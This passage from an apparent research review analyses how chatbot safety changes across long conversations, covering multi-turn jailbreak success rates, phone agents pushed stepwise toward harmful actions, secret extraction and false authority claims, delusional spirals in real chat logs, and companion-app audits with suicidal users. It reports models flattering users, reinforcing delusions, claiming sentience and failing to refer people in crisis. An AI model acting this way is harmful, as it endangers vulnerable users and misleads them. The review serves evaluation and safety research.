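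Each model received 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 466 longer attacks in which the attacker could adapt. The table gives the attack success rates for five of the models. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22 points |
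| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +13 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55 points |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26 points |

The two figures for each model don't show the shape of its curve. The first is the share of single messages that worked, and the second is the share of longer attacks that eventually worked. Conley and Chang don't break the second figure down by turn, so it could reflect a steady rise in risk, a jump at turn 2, or no decline in safety at all. If GPT-5.4 had a constant 2.7% risk at every turn, about 24% of ten-turn attacks would succeed, almost exactly the reported rate.

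Multi-turn attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded less often than single-turn attacks, either because they had less effective openings or because the two tests counted success differently. If the longer attacks had opened with the same messages as the single-turn test, about 34% would have succeeded immediately, and further turns could only have added to that. The lower multi-turn rate therefore can't mean that the model became safer as the conversations went on.

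The difference in prompts is the more likely explanation. Cisco's researchers used a separate set of prompts for each test and deliberately included many that were known to work. Many of the single messages rely on a trick in the wording, while the longer attacks rely more on persuasion. Suppose a model complies with 50% of trick requests and 5% of plain ones, regardless of conversation length. It would fail about 34% of the time on a test in which 65% of requests were tricks, and about 8% if only 6% were. These percentages are invented, but they show that the difference in prompts alone could produce the Nova result.

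All three Amazon models in the study did better in the longer attacks, by 26 to 35 points, which suggests that they shared a weakness to something in the single messages. Gemini 3 Pro did 55 points worse in the longer attacks. That difference is too large to dismiss, but part of it may also come from the change of prompts.

### Requests made in sequence

*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone's screen on 43 harmful scenarios, such as copying private information from the screen or confirming a transfer without proper consent. For each scenario, the researchers sent four separate requests in new conversations and ran two conversations in which the user worked towards the same harmful aim over four turns. They ran the agents with and without a short instruction to refuse risky requests, so the study also tests policy adherence.

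| Model | Separate, no instruction | Separate, with instruction | In sequence, no instruction | In sequence, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 62.8% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 53.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 79.1% | 58.1% |

The instruction cut failures on separate requests by 10 to 40 points, and the agents still accepted nearly all the harmless requests used as a check. With the instruction in place, failures were 20 to 21 points higher for every model when the requests came in sequence.

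The instruction lowered GPT's failure rate by 26 points on separate requests and 28 in sequence, and Claude's by 10 and 9. Both models also failed about 20 points more often in sequence without it, so the increase doesn't show that the instruction wears off. It lost much of its effect only for Qwen, where the reduction fell from 40 points to 21. An and colleagues also distinguish a rise in failures from a loss of the instruction's effect.

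The rise of 20 points also does not show that the agents became less safe from one turn to the next. A sequence counts as a failure if any of its four replies advances the harmful aim, so the agent has four chances to fail. Four independent requests, each with GPT's 14.5% risk, would produce at least one failure 47% of the time, but the actual figure for sequences was 34.9%. The calculated and actual figures are 66% and 44% for Claude, and 84% and 58% for Qwen. Independence is a poor assumption here because some scenarios are harder than others, and the early messages in a sequence may ask for less. Still, the comparison makes it hard to interpret the result as a decline in safety over the conversation. For someone deploying such an agent, the total risk over a conversation may be more useful anyway.

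An and colleagues also varied how openly the user stated the aim. With the instruction in place, disguised requests succeeded slightly more often than open ones for all three models. This could mean that the instruction works best when the user names the harm, but for Claude and GPT the difference is three requests out of 86.

### Which rankings hold

Although the slopes depend on the user, the curves arguably still describe the models. If one model does better than another whatever the user does, that ranking is a fact about the models.

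In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested three assistants over five turns, with three different models (simulators) playing the user. Each assistant's rate of sycophancy (agreeing with the user or praising them without good reason) varied by no more than eight points between simulators. With the strongest simulator, failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose by similar amounts for each assistant (25 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 21 for GLM 5.3). On both measures, the assistants ranked in the same order whichever simulator played the user. However, all three simulators followed the same plans, so the test varied who played the user more than the kind of pressure.

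The order is less stable when the request itself changes, as the following comparisons show.

| What changed | Order before, safest first | Order after, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, weakest to strongest (sycophancy, Pulipaka and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same |
| Preset to reactive patients (turns before a breach, Cheng and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 level, DeepSeek-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3, DeepSeek-Chat |
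| Separate requests to sequences (with instruction, An and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Plus | Same |
| Single messages to longer attacks (Conley and Chang) | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Lite, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Keeping a secret to resisting a false claim of authority (Jain and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

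The complete reversal in the last row held up in a larger repeat of the two tasks. Attackers got the secret out of Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 attempts and out of Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. With the false claim of authority, they never succeeded against Claude but succeeded 26 times against Gemini. Averaged over both tasks, the two models would look almost equal. The operator's instructions can also change which model does better. In the study by An and colleagues, Claude did better than GPT without the safety instruction and worse with it, although the gaps were under ten points.

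Large differences between models hold up better than small ones when the kind of pressure changes. Conley and Chang sorted their longer attacks into five kinds of pressure. The average attack success rate across models ranged only from 20% to 30% depending on the kind, while the best and worst models differed by at least 80 points within each kind. Grok 4.1 Fast failed often under all five kinds when its reasoning mode was off, and that setting mattered a great deal in this test.

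Results are most consistent across studies for Google's Gemini Pro models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest collapse rate in Jamil and Schmitt's medication test and the highest overall failure rate in the test by Jain and colleagues, and Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest multi-turn rate of Cisco's 15 models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, the research organization FAR.AI reports breaking the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried. Grok's results are far less consistent, because Grok 4.3 had the lowest collapse rate in the medication test, where the user followed a script. The difference between the Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 results could come from the model version, the user or both.

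## Conversations hundreds of messages long

Most of the tests above stop within 20 turns, and the longest, by Salmani and Lewis, ends at the 51st reply. People who come to harm can talk to a chatbot for far longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages, or roughly 2,500 turns, and one user's log has 121,415 messages over 583 days.

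At least 91.5% of messages belong to the longer half of conversations, so short tests are less adequate than the median length of 14 messages suggests. Companion apps also produce long exchanges. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) includes 98 Character.AI transcripts with a median of 32 turns and a mean of 64, after the researchers had removed very short ones. The ten people in *RealCompanion* (2026) each sent about 30 messages per day of the study, so they would typically exceed the length of a 20-turn test on the first day.

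Short tests are bad at detecting slow changes. Suppose a behaviour starts at 16% of replies and becomes four points more common with every 100 messages. Over ten turns (20 messages), it rises by only 0.8 points, and researchers would need about 33,000 independent replies at each end to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Over 400 messages, it doubles to 32%. Judging replies one at a time can also mislead. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows a user losing touch with reality.

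Context depth is the number of earlier messages in the model's input when it writes a reply. It can differ from the length of the conversation, because a chat product may summarize old messages or add memories from other conversations.

### Adding up to 400 earlier messages

DelusionEval, published in August 2026, has the best data on context depth. Its main test replays windows of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people. For GPT-5.4 only, Moore and colleagues also added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window. The window didn't change, so they could compare replies to the same user message at different depths.

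The test covers 16 behaviours in five categories. Delusional behaviour includes endorsing impossible beliefs and claiming to be sentient. Relationship behaviour includes declaring love or friendship and claiming a unique connection with the user. Sycophancy includes praising the user and calling the user's ideas historic.

| Category | GPT-5.4, window only | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|---|
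| Delusional behaviour | 15.6% | about +4 points |
| Relationship behaviour | 11.1% | about +6 points |
| Discouraging harm | 63.2% | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | about 21% | no clear effect |
| Facilitating harm | under 1% | no clear effect |

The most worrying result is that when users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 did not discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the window alone and in 41.1% with 350 more messages. Failing to discourage self-harm is much less serious than encouraging it, which GPT-5.4 never did at the short depth in the windows chosen to test for encouragement.

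GPT-5.4's decline averages 0.06 points per turn over the 350 messages, or about 175 turns. Salmani and Lewis's models lost 0.4 to 0.5 points per reply even in the slow part of their curves, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate rose by 24 points in a single turn of the medication test. A decline as slow as GPT-5.4's matters only because these conversations are so long.

Moore and colleagues plot the share of replies showing each behaviour against context depth, up to 400 extra messages. Delusional behaviour rises with depth and discouragement of violence falls. They report no threshold or plateau in either curve, but the changes in the table come from a straight-line fit, which would hide any threshold or plateau, so the results don't show whether the decline is gradual.

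The 95% intervals around the points come from repeatedly resampling the participants and then each participant's conversations. This is the right approach because replies in one person's log tend to resemble each other, but there are few people to resample, with four participants behind the windows on discouraging violence and six behind those on discouraging self-harm.

### Different windows at different depths

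At each depth, Moore and colleagues kept only the windows with enough earlier messages, because a window near the start of a conversation doesn't have 350 messages before it. The starting point included all the windows. Two behaviours had no usable windows left at 350 or 400 messages.

Short conversations drop out as depth increases, which could by itself make the failure rate rise. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails to discourage self-harm in 20% of replies in windows from short conversations and 40% in windows from long ones, regardless of depth. If the two kinds are equally common at the start, the overall failure rate there is 30%. At a depth of 350, only the long conversations remain, so the rate is 40%.

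Those numbers are invented, but the published 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's score on the full set of self-harm windows. For delusional behaviour and discouraging violence, Moore and colleagues also plotted results for the same windows at every depth, which removes the problem. They don't report such a plot for self-harm, so the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% is less certain than it appears.

The judge may also contribute to the slope. GPT-5.1 read the whole history before scoring a reply, so it read 400 more messages at the greatest depth than at the start. When researchers checked the scoring method against human labels, they supplied only three earlier messages. Rescoring the same replies with a short history would show how much of the slope comes from the judge.

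It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond GPT-5.4. Testing it took 28 runs and cost $1,854, more than half of the project's spending on model calls. The comparisons between releases and between reasoning settings all used the short windows. Other models might even improve as a conversation gets longer, as the safer ones did in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), which used a long simulated conversation.

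Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) lets approved researchers use the short windows for non-commercial work. Moore and colleagues withheld the longer histories because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details.

### Separating length from content

Adding 100 messages from these logs makes the input longer, but it also adds dozens of replies that may contain the behaviour being tested. GPT-5.4 might simply continue the pattern. To separate the two effects, Moore and colleagues fitted this equation for each category:

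y = a + b × (extra messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing the behaviour / 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b is the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies with the same behaviour stays constant, and c is the effect of a ten-point increase in that share. The changes in the table above are the values of b. Since b is clearly different from zero for three categories, Moore and colleagues conclude that a conversation's depth has an effect beyond that of the accumulated behaviour.

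The slope of the plotted curve is not the same as b, which holds the share constant. The researchers chose windows in which the behaviour was unusually common. In the windows for endorsing delusions, 85% of the original replies endorsed them, compared with about 29% of chatbot messages in the full logs. Adding earlier messages will therefore often lower the share. If a lower share makes the behaviour less likely, the plotted curve will rise less steeply than b suggests.

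The equation also controls for only one feature of the content. A hundred more messages might bring in pet names, private rituals, a theory of physics and a character that the chatbot has been playing for days, and b includes the effects of all these as well as the effect of length. b also includes any difference between the windows that remain at great depths and those that drop out. Adding the same amount of harmless conversation instead would isolate the effect of length.

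Sycophancy may show no clear effect because it doesn't require content from earlier messages. A model can praise an idea in its first reply, but it needs some history to talk about a shared past or stay in a role. This explanation is only a guess.

### Replaying another model's replies

At a depth of 350 messages, GPT-5.4's input contains roughly 175 replies that it didn't write, most of them probably by GPT-4o. If GPT-5.4 had written the earlier replies itself, it might have challenged the user's belief at turn 5 and never reached the point being tested, so the result may overstate how often it would behave this way. The overstatement could grow with depth, because a longer history contains more of GPT-4o's behaviour for GPT-5.4 to stay consistent with.

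Other features of the test lower the estimate. Moore and colleagues preferred windows that made sense without the earlier conversation, so the added messages probably matter less in these windows than in others. The replay also leaves out the original products' memory systems and hidden instructions.

When Moore and colleagues replayed the short windows to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They expected a gap because they had selected conversations that went badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad conversation tends to be less bad. But the original chatbot may also have had hundreds of earlier messages in its input, whereas GPT-4o had at most 20 in the replay, so context depth may explain some of the gap. Running GPT-4o with the longer histories would show how much.

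A new conversation may not start at zero depth, because its first turn can carry over part of a much longer history. One user in the logs asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one conversation after another, revising it along the way.

### Does length cause the behaviour?

In the original logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience are more common in longer conversations. After either side declared romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues leave open whether these topics keep people talking or appear because safeguards have weakened in long conversations.

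Their analysis can't distinguish between the two. For each behaviour, they fitted

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message shows the behaviour, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The number of messages remaining is the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so once that fraction is fixed, it depends only on the total length. For example, a message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 messages after it, and one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. The coefficient b therefore mostly measures whether the behaviour occurs in longer conversations, and contains almost no information about what happens afterwards.

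If chatbots declared love only after message 100, and users stopped when they had planned to, short conversations would contain no declarations and b would be positive. It would also be positive if an early declaration persuaded users to keep talking.

Differences between users could also explain the link, since someone looking for a romantic partner may talk for longer and invite more expressions of romantic interest from the chatbot. The counts give some support to this. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 22% of all their messages, but the average rate across the 19 users was only 9%, so these messages are concentrated among the heaviest users. Claims of sentience are spread more evenly, at 24% of all messages and an average of 21% per user.

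Better tests would need only the labels that Moore and colleagues already have:

- To find out whether declarations prolong conversations, they could take every conversation that reached message 20, split them by whether a declaration had occurred by then, and compare how much longer they lasted. Comparing conversations by the same user would remove differences between people.
- To find out whether length brings on declarations, they could take only conversations of at least 400 messages and plot the rate of declarations by message number. The same conversations would then contribute to every point on the curve.

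DelusionEval provides some evidence that conversation length, or what comes with it, has an effect. It replays conversations with the user's messages fixed, so the model's replies can't prolong them. Relationship behaviour still became more common as depth increased, so at least part of the link is probably due to long histories causing the behaviour. There is no comparable experiment on whether the behaviour prolongs conversations.

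Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used statistics rather than an experiment to study the direction of influence, since deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. They analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people, drawn largely from the same logs. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages from either side will do so, an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when the chatbot could influence the user than when it couldn't. This supports a feedback loop, but it concerns the spread of delusions, not the length of conversations.

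Of the four kinds of influence, the chatbot's influence on its own later replies was the strongest. It raised the log-odds of a delusional reply by 1.09 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the other three (chatbot on user, user on chatbot, and user on their own later messages). This fits the idea that models stay consistent with their earlier replies, but staying on one subject could produce much of this pattern, as it could in the tests by Simhi and colleagues.

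Mehta and colleagues also estimated that half of a chatbot message's effect on the chatbot's later replies is gone after about 2.5 replies, and only about 6% is left after ten. If GPT-5.4 behaves similarly, the first 20 to 40 added messages should account for most of the depth effect, because replies early in a window otherwise follow almost no history. Messages from 300 places back should have little effect. The curve would rise quickly and flatten out, so "four points per 100 messages" would describe it poorly. But their model assumes a single rate of fading, so it could easily miss a weak influence that lasts for hundreds of messages. Comparing the same windows at depths of 0, 40 and 400 would test this.

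## Companion apps and chat products

Most of the curves so far describe models that researchers tested through a programming interface (API), which lets software exchange text with a model. Users of ChatGPT, Character.AI or Replika talk to a product built on a model. The company adds layers between the user and the model, and each can change the curve.

| Layer | What it does | Possible effect on the curve |
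|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets the company's rules | Better level, but a steeper decline if the instructions lose influence |
| Persona | Gives the model a character to play, such as a friend or partner | Different level, and a slope that could go either way |
| Memory | Adds notes from earlier conversations or summarizes old messages | First turn starts partway along the curve, or the model loses an earlier sign of danger |
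| Filter | Blocks text that a separate program flags | Fewer unsafe replies reach the user at every turn |
| Rerouting | Passes sensitive messages to another model | Sudden step, up or down |

If a product's filter blocks 80% of unsafe replies at every turn, and the model's unsafe rate rises from 5% to 40%, users will see a rise from 1% to 8%. The slope is a fifth as steep in percentage points, but the rate still rises eightfold. A filter that reads only the latest reply might also catch a smaller share of unsafe replies later in the conversation, when more of the meaning depends on earlier messages.

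These layers vary by company. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), based on interviews with 20 users of AI companions, reports meaningful differences between platforms in memory, safeguards and customization. The safety curve for one app may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

### The same models through the API and the chat window

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT window. It ran 14 scenarios in each of the four combinations of model and interface, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The scenarios involved conspiracy theories, early mania or psychosis, and open-ended speculation. Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. In the ChatGPT window tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

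Two human assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply. They gave every instance of a behaviour 1 to 3 points for strength, and a reply could contain several instances. The table gives average points per reply from the human graders.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat window | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
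| Escalating the story or emotions | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in the chat window than through the API. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat window, but with 14 conversations per condition, its differences could easily be due to chance. No fixed correction would turn an API result into a result for the product.

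The interface also changed the shape of GPT-4o's curve. Through the API, the model reinforced delusions and escalated strongly from the start. In the chat window, ChatGPT's extra layers reduced both behaviors at first but made the decline steeper, and after turn 15 the two versions behaved about equally badly. A single-message test would have missed this convergence and made the product look much safer.

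Fading instructions would produce that pattern, but rerouting could too. OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this happens through the API. In the chat window, GPT-4o's protective behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania and psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. One grader said that a GPT-4o conversation seemed more like GPT-5. If some of the replies came from GPT-5, the chat-window curve for GPT-4o mixes two models.

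Average scores miss changes over the conversation, most clearly for referral. In the chat window, the two models' averages were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.85, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and peaked near the end. The referral curves are probably the most reliable, because the two human graders agreed more closely on referral than on any other behaviour (a correlation of 0.68, against 0.09 for harmful advice).

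GPT-5 peaked late, but its late responses still had problems. In one conversation, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing. ChatGPT kept encouraging the user as if this were plausible.

The graders' notes describe abrupt changes within single conversations. In one, GPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help for about five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after turn 7. In another, the model suggested rest and a crisis line only towards turn 15. GPT-5 once made an "abrupt 180" and urged the user to get help. These notes are impressions, and Kirgis and colleagues chose which ones to publish, but the notes are consistent with the idea that smooth averages can hide sudden shifts both towards and away from safe behaviour.

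The date of a test can matter as much as the interface. In August 2025, a benchmark found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in GPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated its 14 scenarios in early October, under the same model name, they found much more protective than harmful behaviour. They also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which prevent one conversation from influencing the next, so their results don't show how memory affects the curve.

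### Audits of companion apps

ChatGPT is a general assistant, whereas companies market companion apps as friends, partners or confidants. Researchers have tested several of these apps with users in distress.

In two audits, a person played the user. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), one investigator posed as a teenager in crisis with 15 companion platforms and ten general chatbots. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark posed as three troubled teenagers with ten chatbots, for 15 to 30 minutes at a time. Clark pressed each chatbot to support six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school.

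Two larger audits used simulated users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash play nine people, most with a condition such as depression or an eating disorder. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B play six suicidal users in 960 conversations. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half.

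| Audit | Turns | Companion apps | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | Not stated | Referral in 11.1% of conversations | 73.3% |
| Clark | Not stated | Bad ideas endorsed, out of six: Nomi 5, Replika 3, two Character.AI therapists 1 and 3 | ChatGPT 1, Gemini 1 |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Up to 15 per scenario | Harmful replies: Replika 15.2%, Character.AI 35.7% | Not tested |
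| Liao, Lim and colleagues | 20 | At least one referral: 5.4% with suicidal thoughts, 17.9% with a plan | 82.9% and 96.7% |

These are all single rates rather than curves, but one of them limits what its curve can look like. If only 5.4% of 20-turn conversations contained any referral, then the referral rate at any single turn cannot have been above 5.4%. For users with suicidal thoughts, the problem with these apps is therefore that the referral rate was low from the first turn to the last, with almost no room to decline.

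The wide gap in referral seems reliable, since it appears with both a human and a simulated user. The rates of harmful replies are less certain. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies from Replika in their scenario on active suicidal thoughts, but it contained only about 32 replies. Liao, Lim and colleagues counted an average of about six harmful behaviours per Replika conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts, and 18 when the user had a plan. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies define harm, because the behaviour Liao, Lim and colleagues flagged most often in Replika at the earlier stage was playing down or deflecting what the user had disclosed.

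Both figures are approximate. The 15.2% for Replika includes about 40 exchanges of small talk per simulated user, and without them it would be close to 20%. Juneja and Lomidze's automated safety labels matched human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250 replies. Liao, Lim and colleagues had six experts review the definition of each behaviour, but not GPT-5.4's labelling of the transcripts.

Their results also show no clear divide between companion apps and general chatbots. Grok 4.3 averaged 12 harmful behaviours per conversation, as many as Replika, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Grok had the lowest collapse rate in Jamil and Schmitt's medication test, but they ran it without a system prompt. Liao, Lim and colleagues used the public chat product, so the layers it adds to the model may explain the difference. The change of subject from antibiotics to suicide could explain it equally well.

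Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, publishes testers' impressions rather than rates. For its review *Claude*, testers used Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 through accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Within a conversation, Claude kept directing users in crisis towards help even when they pushed back. It also refused some questions that might have seemed harmless in isolation, because the user had shown signs of distress earlier. But when testers opened a new chat, Claude sometimes gave them detailed information about harmful substances that it had just refused to provide, even with memory switched on.

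In this case a longer conversation made the product safer, but starting a new one removed the protection. Neither a test that starts every conversation from scratch nor a single long conversation would detect this.

The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes youth tests by Common Sense Media and others in which most chatbots offered crisis resources. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful content 44% of the time. This is also a single rate, so it doesn't show how safety changes over a conversation.

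### Why there is no curve for a companion app

No one seems to have published a curve of safety against turn count for any companion app, partly because the apps are hard for researchers to access. Most have no API, so Juneja and Lomidze had to automate a web browser. They kept the number of accounts low to limit the load on the platforms. They also cite court rulings and Justice Department guidance to defend good-faith research on platforms, which suggests that terms of use are a concern for anyone who automates these conversations.

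Companies also update companion apps and their models without notice or public version numbers, so Liao, Lim and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of May to July 2026. On Character.AI, users have created tens of millions of characters, each with its own persona, so there isn't one product to measure. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. The paper examines the design of five, including manipulative features and erotic content, but not how safety changes over a conversation.

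Access can't be the whole explanation, though, because the data for a curve already exist. GPT-5.4 labelled every turn of the 960 conversations, half of which were with companion apps, and Liao, Lim and colleagues let approved researchers use the dataset. They could plot the 9,600 companion-app replies by turn without running new conversations.

That plot would be fairer if it counted turns from the first disclosure of suicidal thoughts, because users disclose them at different points. One simulated teenager hints at suicide in her first message, while a middle-aged man first mentions such thoughts at turn 5. The plot would also need a rule for filter interventions. In one Character.AI conversation, a filter intervened at turn 18, long after the user had disclosed a plan, and at turn 19 the character went back to elaborating on the plan. Counting that intervention as a recovery would overstate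 the improvement.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* analyses logs of real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, about 47,000 turns in all. It estimates how likely each chatbot is to give advice, ask questions or respond in other ways, given the user's current state of vulnerability. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask questions and stay present. The estimates don't account for how far into the conversation a turn occurs, so they can't show whether the same disclosure gets a worse answer later in the conversation.

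Even a complete curve from these audits would stop at turn 20, which is less than 1% of the way through the longest conversation that Moore and colleagues analysed.

### What a warm persona should do

No curve is available for companion apps, so the best available evidence comes from general models that play a character. This evidence is relevant because many people use general chatbots as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had sought companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the past year. Most of that third had used a general-purpose product, and only 5% of them had used a dedicated companion.

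A warm persona should lower the overall level of safety, because the role of a devoted friend who is always there favours agreeing with the user and conflicts with referring them to someone else. Its effect on the slope is less obvious. Each affectionate reply gives the model more to stay consistent with, which should make the decline steeper. But if the persona instruction loses influence as the conversation goes on, the model should drift back towards its usual, safer behaviour.

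Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, found the second pattern. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, in dialogues of more than 100 turns. At ten points in each dialogue, they inserted questions from a standard safety test. At first the models complied with harmful requests more often in character than without a persona. Over the dialogue they refused more of these requests, until they refused about as often as they did without a persona. The models also became worse at staying in character.

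Safety here improves as the conversation gets longer, but this may not carry over to companion apps. None of the characters was a caring companion, and the harmful questions were unrelated to the conversation before them. An app could also repeat the character's description at every turn, which might stop the persona from fading and keep safety at its lower starting level.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real companion use. Ten general-purpose models played friends, partners and other companions, matched to 1,300 invented users. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and pressed for a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation or control. The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each conversation contained the harm. The last row of the table is calculated from the average at one turn.

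| Unsafe conversations | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Constant, independent risk of 9.8% per turn | 9.8% | 26.6% | 40.3% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna stayed safe in nearly 95% of the longest conversations, so the companion role doesn't make failure inevitable. The average failure rate rose with conversation length, but more slowly than it would have if the risk at each turn were constant, so the rise doesn't show that safety declines.

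The four lengths don't really form one curve either. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 16.4% first became unsafe at turn 1. That is about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations, less than half the 9.8% failure rate in one-turn conversations. Perhaps the simulated user pushed less hard at the start when it had more turns, or the judge didn't always cite the earliest unsafe reply.

The same figures give an estimated hazard within the seven-turn conversations of about 5% at turn 1, 6% per turn at turns 2 and 3, 5% at turns 4 and 5, and 3% at turns 6 and 7. The user's pressure could explain the small early rise, and the later fall could occur because fragile scenarios had already failed. *CompanionSafe* doesn't test the same models with the same users without giving the models a character to play, so it can't isolate the persona's effect on either level or slope.

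Liao, Lim and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by testing Character.AI's "Best Friend", "Therapist" and "Bully Cheerleader" characters, which all ran on the same underlying model.

| Harmful behaviours per conversation | Best Friend | Therapist | Bully Cheerleader |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has suicidal thoughts | 10.6 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| User has a plan | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.7 |

The friend did the least harm to users who had suicidal thoughts, largely because it almost never shamed them, but it did the most harm to users who had a plan. It affirmed these users' harmful beliefs about twice as often as the bully did and encouraged steps towards the plan more than twice as often. Replika showed a similar weakness in tests by Juneja and Lomidze. When users stated a risky intention, 72% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies were harmful.

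This suggests how warmth could steepen a curve even if the persona never changes, since a persona that agrees with the user becomes more dangerous as the user's messages do. If a user moved from thoughts to a plan halfway through a conversation, these figures imply that the friend's harmful behaviours would roughly double, while GPT-5.5's would fall from 3.0 to 1.3 per conversation. Liao, Lim and colleagues tested the two stages in separate conversations, so nobody has yet observed that change within a single conversation.

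## Whether newer model generations decline less

In tests by Liao, Lim and colleagues, GPT-5.5 behaved better with users who had a suicide plan than with users who only had suicidal thoughts. A model that becomes more careful as the danger becomes clearer could have a level or even rising safety curve. OpenAI and Anthropic both report large gains in long conversations for their newer models, but most of their published figures don't measure the rate of decline.

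A newer model's curve is flatter if its safety changes less from turn to turn than the older model's on the same test. For example, if both models give 20% unsafe replies at turn 1, but at turn 20 the older model gives 40% and its successor gives 25%, the successor's curve is flatter. All four of these successors have flatter curves than their older models.

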